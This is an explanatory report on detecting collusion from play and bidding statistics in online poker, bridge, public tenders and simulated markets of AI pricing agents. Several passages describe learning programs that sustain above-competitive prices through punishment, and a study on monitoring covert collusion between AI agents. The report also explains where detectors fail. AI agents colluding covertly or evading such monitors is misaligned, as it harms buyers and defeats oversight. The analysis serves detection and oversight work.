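# Detecting collusion from play and bidding statistics: online poker, auctions and markets of AI agents

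## What is collusion, and what can statistics show about it?

Collusion occurs when two or more competitors act together for their joint benefit at the expense of others. Poker players, road builders, dairies and vitamin makers have all colluded. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) cites a survey that put the median price increase from collusion at around 25%.

Colluders hide their collusion, so investigators often have little evidence beyond the record of how everyone behaved. Online poker sites search their records of play, and competition authorities, the government bodies that enforce the laws against cartels, search bids and prices. Economists are now trying similar reasoning on AI programs that set prices and bid on their own. In all these settings, statistics can show that behaviour departs from what honest competitors would do, but only after someone has worked out how honest competitors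 would behave.

### A hand of poker and a sealed bid

In Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker, each player gets two private cards, called hole cards, which an online site can see but opponents cannot. Betting then runs for up to four rounds. The dealer turns up three shared cards after the first round and one more after each of the next two. On their turn, players can fold (give up the hand and any money they have put in the pot), call (match what the others have bet) or raise (bet more). If several players are still in at the end, the best five-card hand made from hole cards and shared cards wins the pot. The site records the cards, bets and results of each deal in a hand history. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) gives a simple example of collusion in which, whenever one partner raises, the other raises again, whatever cards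 they hold. A third player with a decent hand, who would have called one raise, now has to match two and folds. The pair therefore wins more pots than it would with the same cards if the partners played independently. Partners can also soft-play, betting less aggressively against each other than against the rest of the table.

In a sealed-bid tender, a town that wants a road resurfaced describes the job, and each contractor submits a price without seeing the others. The town opens the bids together and usually gives the work to the lowest bidder. An honest bidder has to guess how much to bid, because a higher bid earns more if it wins but is less likely to win. In bid rigging, the bidders arrange who will win and at what price, so that they no longer have to guess. Suppose three contractors agree beforehand that one of them will get the road for $1.2 million, when competition would have brought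 the price down to $1 million. The other two submit cover bids of $1.25 million and $1.3 million, which are meant to lose and make the tender look competitive. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) list other names for this practice, including "complementary", "courtesy", "token" and "symbolic" bidding. In return, the losers may get a turn at winning later or a subcontract on the same road.

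### Cheating, agreements and tacit collusion

Mazrooei and colleagues distinguish collusion from cheating, which they define as using actions or information that the structure of the game does not permit. Two poker players who tell each other their hole cards over the phone are cheating, because each learns something the game is supposed to keep from him. Partners who always re-raise are colluding. They use only information they are allowed to have, and each raise is a legal move that anyone could have made. The raises are wrong because of their purpose, which shows only when someone looks at the two players' moves together.

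Most people use the word more loosely. The policy of Replay Poker, an online poker site, places soft play, "implicit collusion" and the sharing of hole cards on one spectrum of offences. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, requires sites to act against both collusion and cheating. In this wider usage, sharing hidden information is one form of collusion, but the distinction is still useful for detection. A site that can see every hole card can check whether a player acted as if he knew a card he should not have known, but to detect the re-raisers it has only the pattern of their bets.

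The contractors in the example talked, agreed on who would win, and bid accordingly. Economists call this explicit collusion, and they call a group of firms that practises it a cartel. The firms usually share hidden information too, because a contractor cannot safely place a cover bid without some idea of the price it has to exceed.

Tacit collusion is collusion that the parties sustain by responding to each other's behaviour, without communication or agreement. Suppose the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road have each noticed that the other matches any price cut within the hour. A cut then brings in few extra customers and reduces the profit on every litre, so neither owner cuts, and both charge more than they would if each expected the other to keep their price unchanged. Drivers lose just as they would from a secret deal, but in most countries only the deal is illegal.

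Market data rarely show whether collusion is tacit or explicit. In the 1950s, seven firms bidding to install conductor cables for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company in the United States, each bid $198,438.24. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari (2012) point out in *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications* that independent bidders have almost no chance of submitting bids that match to all eight digits, so the firms must have coordinated somehow, "explicitly or implicitly". The bids don't show which of the two it was. Harrington admits with some regret that his survey of detection methods largely ignores the distinction, because economists do not yet have a theory of how the two would differ in the data.

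### The competitive benchmark and the profit index

Judging whether a price is too high requires a price to compare it with. Economists generally use the competitive benchmark, which is the price or profit expected when each party chooses its own best response to what the others are doing. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used a two-seller market that many later experiments on pricing programs have borrowed. The sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs $1 to make. They set their prices simultaneously in repeated rounds. Buyers choose one product or neither, and when the prices differ, some but not all switch to the cheaper product. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that the competitive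 price in this market is $1.473. When both sellers charge this price, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both products would charge $1.925.

Calvano and colleagues put profits on a scale between these two points. The profit index is

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. Their demand formula gives the following values, with profits in dollars per potential buyer in each period.

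| Price charged by both sellers | Profit per seller | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| $1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 |
| $1.70 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| $1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 |
| $2.50 | 0.160 | −0.55 |

The profit index does not rise in proportion to price. A price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices brings in 71% of the extra profit, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. At $2.50, so many buyers leave that the index is negative, even though the remaining buyers pay a dollar more than they would under competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of sellers built on language models, therefore reports an index of prices alongside the index of profits. Small positive values can also result from rounding. The programs in the original experiment could choose from only 15 prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list was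 enough to raise the index to about 0.12.

When two sellers both charge $1.925, each has a reason to undercut the other. The most profitable cut is to about $1.66, which raises the undercutter's profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and leaves the other seller with 0.201, less than it would earn under competition. Punishment, a response by rivals that makes undercutting unprofitable, can keep the price high. *Behavioral Screening and the Detection of Cartels* (Harrington, 2006) sets out the condition that the profit lost during the punishment, discounted because it comes later, must at least equal the one-off gain. Here the gain is about 0.07. If the rival returns to the competitive price for one period, the undercutter loses about 0.11 in that period. One period of punishment therefore deters any seller that values next period's profit at two-thirds or more of today's. The sellers need not communicate,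 but each must be able to see what the other charged.

### Why a high price is not enough

The competitive price in this example is already 47% above cost, so an observer who used cost as the benchmark would wrongly accuse the two sellers of collusion. The competitive price also depends on the number of sellers. In the four-seller version of the market that *Who Leads and Who Collects* uses, it falls to about $1.33, so a price of $1.47, which is competitive with two sellers, would be suspicious with four.

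In a real industry, the investigator doesn't know the demand formula. Harrington warns against treating a high margin over cost as a sign of collusion, because patents, very distinctive products and customers' difficulty in comparing prices also produce high margins, and he suspects that these are far more common than cartels. An economist who uses the wrong model of competition may also miss a cartel, because the cartel may have raised prices from near cost only to the level that the model predicts. He thinks a sharp rise in the margin is a better clue than a high level, since a change in costs or demand big enough to explain the rise should be visible.

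Simulated markets remove much of this difficulty, because the researcher wrote the cost and demand formulas. But firms can earn profits above the competitive level without colluding, so *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes too far in holding that only collusion can produce them. Calvano and colleagues insist that prices above the benchmark do not by themselves prove collusion, because the sellers may have failed to find their best price. They cite an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak with Q-learners, simple learning programs that keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Those programs held back output, which raises prices, and did so even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such a program cannot punish anyone, so its high prices look more like bad learning than collusion.

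Later work has found other ways that programs can arrive at high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that programs which estimate demand with a wrong model, then choose the best price under that model, can settle above the competitive level without any threats. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), learning programs bid high in several simulated power markets. In two cases they punished departures from the high bids, as tacit colluders would, but some of the excess remained when the researchers made the programs shortsighted. In another case bids were also too high but there was no punishment, and the more likely cause was the layout of the grid, which protected some producers from competition. The price level alone was not enough to distinguish these cases.

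Even a direct check on incentives can leave it unclear whether programs are colluding. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, ran pairs of learning programs in the two-seller market and found that learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of simulations. When punishment did not support the high prices, the programs were not colluding by the strict definition, but they had almost no incentive to compete harder, because a price cut would typically have gained them only a few hundredths of a percent.

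A customer pays the same whether a high price comes from collusion or from software that prices badly. But Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop software that prices badly, while programs that price well and still collude would stay in use.

### Screening and proof

A screen is a statistical test that ranks or flags suspicious behaviour for investigation without proving collusion. Harrington places screening first in a three-stage process, where it picks out markets worth a closer look. Verification then tries systematically to rule out competition as the explanation, taking account of costs, demand and other possible causes of the pattern. Finally, prosecution has to persuade a court. *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (Harrington and Imhof, 2022) describes a case in South Africa, where a screen of the cement industry gave the competition authority grounds for a surprise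 inspection. The inspection prompted firms to confess in return for leniency, and convictions followed, based on evidence gathered after the screen.

Abrantes-Metz and Bajari describe two common kinds of screen. Some look for events that would be very improbable if everyone acted independently, like the seven identical cable bids. Others compare a market with a similar one that is presumably free of collusion. In the 1980s, organised crime ran a "concrete club" in New York that rigged the larger contracts. Concrete there cost 70% more than in other American cities, and few other things had such a large price difference.

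Neither method proves collusion, because rejecting one model of honest behaviour does not rule out all the others. Harrington gives an example from a study of road-repair bids in the American Midwest. Honest bids should be unrelated once the analyst has allowed for everything the bidders could all see, so a remaining correlation between two firms' bids is suspicious. But the bids would also move together without collusion if both firms got a quote from the same subcontractor. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) notes that correlated prices may come from an agreement, tacit collusion or coincidence. Mazrooei and colleagues' poker method scores pairs of players by tabulating how each player's actions affect the others' winnings. They liken it to Harrington's screening and claim only that it helps a human investigator decide whom to look at first.

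### How many flags are right?

A screen can flag an honest player, firm, tender or agent (a false positive) or miss a colluding one (a false negative). If collusion is rare, most of the cases a screen flags can be innocent, even if it seldom makes either mistake.

Suppose cartels have rigged 50 of 1,000 tenders, and a screen correctly classifies 90% of the rigged tenders and 90% of the honest ones. It flags 45 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones, so about 32% of the 140 flagged tenders are rigged. The screen is still useful, because a tender picked at random has only a 5% chance of being rigged, but a 32% chance is far from enough to justify a fine.

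The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of tenders that cartels have rigged. If they had rigged 10 of the 1,000 tenders instead of 50, only 8% of the same screen's flags would be correct, and if they had rigged 300, 79% would be.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more rigged tenders. If a screen found all 50 rigged tenders but still flagged a tenth of the honest ones, about 34% of the tenders it flagged would be rigged. If it found only 45 but wrongly flagged just 1% of the honest ones, that share would be about 83%. Running a second, equally good screen on the 140 tenders originally flagged would raise the share to about 81%, though it would miss a few more rigged ones. This works only if the two screens make unrelated mistakes. The second screen would add little if, for example, both mistook the effects of a shared subcontractor for collusion.

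Too many flags can make a screen hard to use. In 2006, South Korea's competition authority launched an automatic system that scored public tenders for signs of bid rigging. The OECD reports that so many tenders received high scores that the authority had difficulty choosing which to investigate. The authority later reworked the system.

Nobody can do the calculation properly for real cartels, because nobody knows the base rate. Harrington and Imhof point out that we know only about the cartels that were discovered, and we can't infer from them how many went undiscovered. Harrington guesses that collusion is rare in most economies, so he is pessimistic about screens that flag a market merely for having features that make collusion easy, such as few firms and identical products, since most such markets probably have no cartel. He had heard, though, that the Dutch authority used such a screen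 with some success and uncovered collusion in the shrimp industry. He had also heard that the Dutch economy might be full of cartels, which would make the same screen right far more often there than elsewhere.

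## How can colluding players be found in poker hand records?

An online poker site has better records than most investigators of collusion, because its hand histories include even the hole cards of players who folded, and it can retrieve every hand two accounts have played together. But it usually doesn't know which accounts belong to colluders, and a search for known tricks will miss new ones. Researchers have therefore looked for more general signs: actions that help a partner at the other players' expense, actions by two players that are more closely related than the game explains, and actions that make sense only if the player knows someone else's cards.

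### The collusion table

Mazrooei and colleagues reason that if two players collude, each one's actions should improve the other's prospects and harm everyone else's. Winnings are a poor measure of this because the result of a single hand depends mostly on the cards. The researchers therefore attribute each change in a player's prospects to the player who caused it.

The method used by Mazrooei and colleagues requires a value function, which estimates at any point in a hand how much each player will win or lose by the end. They calculated this by assuming that everybody would follow a computer strategy that does not collude from that point on. The calculation uses every player's hole cards, so only the site could run it.

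Suppose that before B acts, the value function puts A's expected winnings at +2 chips, B's at −3 and C's at +1. B re-raises with a poor hand, which makes it expensive for C to stay in, and the estimates change to +6 for A, −4 for B and −2 for C. The re-raise was worth +4 to A, −1 to B and −3 to C. Adding up these changes over all of B's actions in the hand gives B's effect on each player. In general, the effect of player k on player j is

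C(j, k) = the sum, over all of k's actions, of (j's expected winnings after the action − j's expected winnings before it)

When the dealer turns over a card, the change goes into a separate column for chance. The paper gives this example of a finished table for one hand.

| Effect on | of A's actions | of B's actions | of C's actions | of chance | Result of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
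| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The paper prints C's effect on A as +2, but the rows and columns add up only if it is +1.) Apart from the site's fee, poker only moves money between players, so every column sums to zero. A and B may have cheated successfully in this hand even though they lost 30 between them, because the cards cost them 45 and their own actions won back 12 of it.

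That 12 is the pair's total impact score, the combined effect of the two players on their joint winnings:

total impact = C(A, A) + C(A, B) + C(B, A) + C(B, B) = −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12

The marginal impact score compares how each player affects the partner with how the same player affects everyone else on average. Here C is the only other player:

marginal impact = [C(B, A) − C(C, A)] + [C(A, B) − C(C, B)] = [8 − (−5)] + [13 − (−7)] = +33

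The other two pairs have negative scores. A and C get −10 for total impact and −14 for marginal impact, and B and C get −14 and −19. One hand can't prove collusion, so the method averages the tables over all the hands the same players played together.

The value function is this method's benchmark of honest behaviour, and a poor one badly distorts the estimates of players' effects on one another. Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, the master's thesis behind the paper, tried a crude value function that assumes everyone will call for the rest of the hand. Three honest players using the same strategy then appeared to have very large effects on one another, because every fold or raise departed from that assumption. The thesis's figures give the first two players a total impact score of about 295 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the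 two forced bets that start a hand). With a value function built from a good strategy, a similar honest pair scores about 0.2. Mazrooei also proposes learning the value function from past hands on the site, so that it fits how people play there. If many of those people collude, though, the benchmark may partly reflect collusive play.

### Fourteen artificial players

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with known colluders, so they built 14 artificial players. The game was a shortened three-player hold'em with two rounds of betting and three shared cards. An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization produced their strategies by playing the game against itself many times and shifting towards actions that would have done better. Half were strong and half were weak. After the shared cards appeared, the strong players sorted their situations into 3,700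 classes and the weak ones into 25.

To create colluders, the researchers had the algorithm maximise a player's own winnings plus 0.9 times the partner's. The partners learned to help each other without being told to re-raise or soft-play. Weighting the partner's winnings fully would have worked less well, because once the third player had folded, a win by either partner would have counted the same and they would have acted at random. The paper reports that the colluders gained 53 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the thesis lists 59 thousandths for the 0.9 setting and only 4 when the partners' winnings are weighted at 0.3.

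The players included one pair of strong colluders and one pair of weak ones, and each pair colluded only when both partners were at the table. The other ten players were honest. Some played normally, some played defensively, and some were "accidental colluders", each of which always favoured the player on one particular side, left or right. These were meant to resemble poor players whose mistakes happen to help someone. Each of the 364 possible trios played a million hands.

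Winnings alone would have been a weak clue. The two strong colluders finished first and second, winning about 36 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but strong honest players won 32. The weak colluders lost about 12, compared with 15 for a weak honest player, so a site that investigated only its biggest winners would have missed them.

The researchers calculated both scores for all 91 pairs, averaging each pair's scores over the 12 trios that included it. They did this with two value functions. The table below uses the one based on a middling strategy, unlike any player's in the experiment.

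| Pair | Total impact, 1 million hands | Marginal impact, 1 million hands | Total impact, 100,000 hands | Marginal impact, 100,000 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 89.0 | 110.7 | 87.7 | 73.0 |
| Weak colluders | 30.6 | 41.7 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| Two players who favour the right (one strong, one weak) | 34.8 | 123.8 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| Two strong players, one favouring the left and one the right | 36.6 | 35.3 | 38.5 | 20.9 |
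| Highest-scoring other pair | 13.3 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 4.3 |

*(Scores in thousandths of a big blind per hand; the column headings give the number of hands per trio.)*

Both colluding pairs stand out clearly from the 87 pairs outside the top four. With the other value function, based on the strong honest strategy, they had the two highest total impact scores, 100.6 and 38.6. But an accidental pair came third with 37.5, and the margin of error was about 15 either way, so the order of second and third is unreliable.

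Total impact also partly reflects skill. It includes the effect of each player's actions on their own winnings, so two strong players can score above zero without helping each other. In the table's version, the pair with the fifth-highest score is two strong, honest players. Marginal impact avoids this problem by leaving out players' effects on their own winnings.

### How many hands, and how many false positives

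The result with 100,000 hands is encouraging, but that was the number for each trio. Each pair's score combined 12 trios, so it used 1.2 million hands in which both partners were at the table. Mazrooei and colleagues point out that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. At 400,000 a year, a professional would need three years to play 1.2 million hands, with the partner at the table every time. Less data might be enough to catch the strong colluders, who were far ahead, but the weak colluders' marginal impact score fell from 42 to 30 even with this much data.

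The accidental colluders show how the method can produce false positives. Four pairs were clear outliers, but only two of them were colluding. The pair with the highest marginal impact score over a million hands had no agreement to collude. A collusion table measures the effects of actions, which can be the same whether a player helps someone by mistake or on purpose.

As with Harrington's two firms that shared a subcontractor, the pattern has an innocent explanation, but here it could be tested by checking how a suspect plays after the supposed partner leaves the seat. A real colluder would treat the seat differently, while a player who simply favours the seat on the right would keep doing so whoever sat there. The accidental colluders also played poker badly. The strong one that favoured the right lost 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while an equally capable honest player won 32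 thousandths. On a real site, though, nobody knows how much a suspect would have won by playing honestly.

Mazrooei proposes another score, minimum impact, to rank accidental pairs lower. It is the smaller of the two players' contributions to their joint winnings. In the example table, A contributes −3 + 8 = +5 and B contributes 13 − 6 = +7, so the score is +5. A pair scores low if one player gives and the other does nothing in return. But a colluder who always sacrifices chips for the same partner may also contribute little by this measure, at least until the two divide their winnings away from the table.

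No one knows how common such accidents are among human players. The researchers chose to put four accidental colluders among 14 players, so the 50% error rate among the outliers cannot be used to predict the error rate on a real site.

### Actions that move together

A collusion table depends on a good estimate of what each action is worth. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look instead at whether the actions of two players are related. They measure this with mutual information, which says how much knowing one player's action helps in predicting the other's. The standard formula is

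I(X; Y) = the sum, over all pairs of actions x and y, of p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is how often the two actions occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. If the players act independently, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so the logarithm and the mutual information are both zero. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits.

As a simple example, suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors and each stake a dollar per round. If exactly two different moves appear, whoever played the winning move takes the pot, or shares it if two people played it. If all three moves match or all three differ, everyone gets their dollar back. Honest players choose at random, so two of them, A and B, produce each of the nine combinations of moves one-ninth of the time, and the mutual information between their moves is 0.

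Now suppose A and B follow a secret list that keeps them from ever playing the same move. C loses about 17 cents a round on average, whatever C does. Each partner still plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time, so neither looks odd alone. But together they use only six of the nine combinations, each one-sixth of the time, and the mutual information between their moves is log₂(1.5), or about 0.58 bits.

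If the partners use the list in only half of the rounds, chosen at random, their profit falls by half, to about 8 cents a round. Their mutual information falls much further, to about 0.10 bits, so they can hide much of the evidence while keeping a good part of the money. Noise also makes them harder to detect, because even independent players rarely have a measured value of exactly zero. After 100 rounds, chance alone produces about 0.03 bits on average.

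A high value does not show that the two players gain, either. If A and B always played the same move as each other, their mutual information would be 1.58 bits, nearly three times the value for the profitable list, but they would lose money to C. Two strangers who learned the same system from the same book could play this way.

Bonjour and colleagues report that they used mutual information to detect varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extension of the method was effective in poker. Poker is harder because honest players' actions are related too. Players fold more often when they face a raise, and three hearts among the shared cards make everyone without a heart cautious. Because honest players also show mutual information above zero, an analyst has to compare a suspected pair with other pairs in similar situations, or measure only the relationship that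 remains after allowing for the cards and bets that everyone could see. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) lists mutual information among the signals that may lead a monitor to flag exchanges that involve no collusion.

The basic calculation is useful because it requires neither hole cards nor a theory of good play. It could also detect partners who always re-raise each other, because a raise by one would predict a raise by the other unusually well.

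### Acting on hidden cards

When partners tell each other their hole cards, a site can look for something more specific. An honest player's action may depend on that player's own cards and on anything visible to the table. Once those are known, the partner's hole cards should make no difference:

p(action | own cards, public information, partner's cards) = p(action | own cards, public information)

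For example, a site might find 400 situations in which A held a weak hand and B had just called. In 200 of them, B's hidden hand was strong, and A raised 60 times (30%). In the other 200, B's hand was weak, and A raised 20 times (10%). A had no legitimate way to tell these situations apart, so the difference is suspicious. It is about five times its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

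The site has to compare situations where B acted the same way. If B raises with strong hands and A folds to raises, A's folding will depend on B's cards, but only because A saw the raise. Earlier bets can also reveal information about B's cards, so leaving them out of the comparison could make an honest, observant player look guilty. A site that tests many pairs also needs a strict threshold, since a result with a 1% probability of occurring by chance will appear in about 100 of 10,000 honest pairs.

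Information Extraction & Transport's *System and Method for Detecting Collusion in Online Gaming via Conditional Behavior* (2006), a US patent, describes a version of this test. For each action, the program stores both players' hand strengths and what each player did. It then compares several Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. Only the collusion diagram has an arrow from one player's hand strength to the other player's action. The program scores how well each diagram fits the data and alerts the site's security staff if the collusion diagram fits better than the honest ones by a large enough margin.

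The company tested the idea on simulated limit hold'em. Its colluding programs knew each other's cards from the start. A colluder played as if it held its partner's cards when the partner's hand was better than its own and stronger than a set threshold. If only the partners remained, the one with the weaker hand folded. With the lowest threshold, at which the programs colluded most, the collusion diagram fitted better than all the honest ones after about 500 games. This took about 800 games at the middle threshold and 1,000 at the highest.

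That is far fewer than the 1.2 million hands used for each score in the smaller test of collusion tables, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. These colluders crudely played as though they held someone else's cards, and the test checked for exactly that change. The company also picked and scored its diagrams on the same simulated games, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data. According to the patent, the suspicious arrow was absent for "most" honest pairs, but the patent gives no count of the exceptions, so the false positive rate is unknown.

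Information Extraction & Transport argues that colluders cannot easily escape detection, because they profit from hidden information only by acting on it, and acting on it less reduces their profit. This is a good argument when players share cards, but partners who always re-raise each other respond only to visible bets, so a test for the use of hidden information would miss them.

### A suspicious bid in bridge

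The patent's test looks for a pattern over hundreds of games. *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge* (Yan, 2010) proposes judging individual actions by whether an honest player could have had a reason for them. Bridge is a card game in which two pairs of partners first bid for the right to choose the trump suit by promising to win a certain number of rounds, called tricks. Partners may use bids to describe their cards, but the meaning of every bid must be public. Dishonest partners playing online can describe their cards to each other by phone instead.

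For each important decision, Yan's program would list the bids that a player could justify from their own cards and the bidding so far. It would then list the bids that the player could justify if they could also see their partner's cards. A bid that appears only on the second list is suspicious.

Yan applies this by hand to a deal from a real online session. South had five diamonds, including the ace and jack, but only three spades. South's partner, North, used a bid to ask for South's best suit. The honest answer was diamonds, but South bid two spades. North had six spades, including the ace and king, so two spades was an excellent choice for anyone who could see both hands. North's request had been a mistake, and South's odd reply happened to rescue the pair from it.

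The same reasoning works when a player doubles, which raises the stakes on a bet that the opponents will fail. Suppose the defenders need four tricks to beat the opponents. The double is suspicious if the doubler's own cards and the bidding suggested their side would take two tricks, but knowing the partner's cards as well would raise that estimate to four.

South's bid could still have been a lucky guess or a misclick, and Yan warns against labelling anyone a cheat over one or two such plays. A beginner may also make bids that no expert would consider, and a brilliant player may find good bids that the program missed. The evidence is stronger when the same player seems to get lucky repeatedly. Skilled cheats who know the method can respond by using their partner's cards only when they could explain the decision some other way, and Yan accepts that some of them may remain undetectable.

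Yan's paper is a proposal and has no test results. The method is also demanding, because the program must predict what honest players of different abilities would do. In 2010 no bridge program played consistently at expert level, and Yan thought that imitating a particular human was even harder than playing well. But Yan suggested that even a modest program could reduce the number of cases that human experts have to examine.

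### What the methods need

The methods differ mainly in how much they need to know about honest play, and in which partners they are likely to miss.

| Method | Benchmark of honest play | Hole cards needed | Colluders it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion table (Mazrooei and colleagues) | Value function from a good honest strategy | Everyone's | Partners whose gains are small compared with luck |
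| Mutual information (Bonjour and colleagues) | How closely honest players' actions are related | None for the basic measure | Partners who coordinate only now and then |
| Dependence on hidden cards (Information Extraction & Transport) | No direct effect of the partner's cards on a player's actions | Both suspects' | Partners who coordinate bets without sharing cards |
| Bids without an honest reason (Yan) | Model of what a player of the same skill would do | Both suspects' | Partners who avoid bids they could not explain |

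A site could combine these methods, since they rely on different evidence. Partners who always re-raise each other should show up in a collusion table and in the mutual information between their actions, even though they pass the test for hidden cards. If a pair scores high on mutual information but its collusion table shows no benefit to either player, a shared habit is a more likely explanation than collusion. The methods could still make some of the same mistakes, since an accidental colluder could look suspicious on both the collusion table and mutual information.

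To collect more than an isolated suspicious play, all of these methods also need players to keep the same accounts, because they treat a pair of accounts as a pair of people. If a player opens a new account every 300 hands, the site can't detect even the patent's easiest case, which takes about 500 games, unless it can link the accounts. A larger group can spread the evidence across many pairs without changing accounts. Ten colluders form 45 pairs, and if they take turns playing together, each pair produces only a small part of the group's record. Adding up the evidence for the whole group would solve this, but the site would first have to suspect who belonged to it.

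The biggest gap in the evidence is that the poker experiments used synthetic colluders. The researchers wrote the programs, knew which ones were colluding, and gave them no incentive to hide it. In the collusion-table experiment, the colluders' goal, the pair's joint winnings, was nearly the same quantity that the total impact score measures. The company programmed the patent's colluders to act on hidden cards. These results show that the methods can work, but not how often they would catch people who have money at stake and know that the site is watching.

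Work on other games has used real records, which avoids the problem of artificial behaviour. Greige (2022), in *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, searched two datasets, each with more than 170,000 players and 100,000 matches, using an algorithm that picks out unusual cases without needing examples of known colluders. Unusual players aren't necessarily colluding, so someone still has to check. For bridge, Yan suggests comparing a program's flags with the verdicts of expert committees. Yan also suggests an experiment in which some human partners are told to cheat and others to play honestly, while the people running the detector don't know which are which. Poker researchers could run the same experiment to get records of human collusion and a reliable list of who colluded.

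## How well has collusion detection worked on real poker sites?

Poker sites have caught large groups of colluders, though customers have sometimes noticed the collusion first. Most public information comes from cases where a site took action, so outsiders know much more about how sites investigate than about how many colluders they miss.

### From flag to refund

The basic process has changed little in twenty years. In 2005, Sports Illustrated's *Swimming with the Sharks* described a team of more than 50 investigators at PartyPoker, then the largest site, who followed up customer complaints and software alerts about suspicious partnerships. PokerStars, the second largest, used software to flag accounts for suspicious activity, such as often playing at the same table. Its staff could then look up every hand the accounts had played, with all the cards shown. If they found foul play, they could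 freeze the accounts and redistribute the pots.

PartyPoker runs every hand through an in-house detection tool, according to a 2024 interview with Juha Pasanen, the site's head of game integrity, reported in *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?* The tool flags suspicious hands, and specialists in the type of poker being played review them along with other data. Pasanen's team includes data analysts and former professional players. PartyPoker tells anyone who reports a suspected cheat whether it took action and why, but privacy law prevents it from giving details about the other player.

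Pasanen did not explain how the tool scores a hand, so outsiders can't tell whether it resembles the collusion tables or the other methods researchers have tested. He also withheld details of how the site finds bots (programs that play without a human) because those details could help their owners avoid detection.

The British Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* require sites to take measures against collusion and cheating, keep records that investigators can use, and be able to suspend accounts. Its guidance suggests recording who played at which table, how much each account won and lost, and every individual bet. It advises sites to look for players who often share tables, players at the same address who share a table, unusual statistics, and suspicious patterns such as chip dumping, in which one player deliberately loses chips to another. It also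 tells sites to investigate customers' complaints.

Sharing a table is weak evidence of collusion without the betting records. If only 40 people regularly play a high-stakes game with six seats, the same honest players will meet every night. Two people at one address could be colluding or just flatmates who both like poker. Table and address records are most useful for deciding whose hands to examine.

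Ontario's regulator, the AGCO, requires a mechanism that stops anyone from playing against themselves or taking more than one seat at a table, while the British guidance lists such steps among measures that may be appropriate. The podcast Darknet Diaries describes a man who controlled several seats at once, so he could see several hands. If two of his seats each held an ace and the other two aces were face up on the table, he knew that no opponent had one. Other players reported him, the site worked out what he was doing and called the police, and he was sentenced to fifteen months in prison.

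### The Double or Nothing ring

In 2010, PokerStars dealt with a collusion ring in its Double or Nothing tournaments. These small tournaments ended when half the players had lost all their chips, and each remaining player received twice the entry fee. Ignoring the site's charge, if ten players paid $50 each, the last five would get $100 each and the others nothing.

Every survivor in this format received the same $100, whether they had thousands of chips or a handful, so a player who was already safe could soft-play a struggling partner, giving up chips without losing any prize money. BBC's *Can the world of online poker chase out the cheats?* reports that a group based in China similarly played less aggressively when one of its members was in danger of elimination.

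The harm to any one opponent could be hard to notice. Suppose four partners at a ten-player table raise their chances of surviving from 50% to 60%. Each gains an average of $10 per tournament. The other six players' chances fall to about 43%, which costs each an average of about $6.70. But a single tournament leaves a player $50 up or down, so an opponent would need to play about 220 tournaments before the expected loss was twice its standard error. Tom Broadbent, one of the players PokerStars compensated, told the BBC that he'd had no idea anyone was cheating him.

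Players on the Two Plus Two poker forum were discussing a Chinese collusion ring on PokerStars in January 2010. *PokerStars Responds To Chinese Collusion Ring Scandal* (Marcus, 2010) reproduces a news report in which PokerStars' security team said the site discovered the ring in early February, soon after the discussion began. The site did not say how long the ring had operated. Its members had played in tournaments with entry fees as low as $10, but they colluded mostly in the $50 and $100 tournaments, the most expensive of this type that PokerStars offered.

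PokerStars closed 38 accounts, while forum posters suspected 46. The difference could include colluders the site missed, honest players the posters wrongly suspected, or both. According to PokerStars, the ring made a net profit of $494,000, or about $13,000 per closed account. The site paid $2.1 million in compensation, more than four times the ring's profit. The BBC reported 25,000 recipients, which works out to an average of $84 each. Broadbent received $16.90 and thought PokerStars owed him much more.

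PokerStars had records of the hands and could review all the cards, as Goldman, its vice president of marketing, had pointed out in 2005, but someone first had to notice the pattern. The company admitted that it needed better proactive systems and better rules for monitoring games.

A former employee told the BBC that PokerStars staff had been so overwhelmed by automatic collusion alerts that they switched the alerts off. PokerStars denied this. It said that staff handled alerts in order of priority, so some low-priority alerts had to wait, but that an alert moved up the queue if the players began to look more suspicious. The company accepted that it had taken longer to respond to complaints about collusion in 2009.

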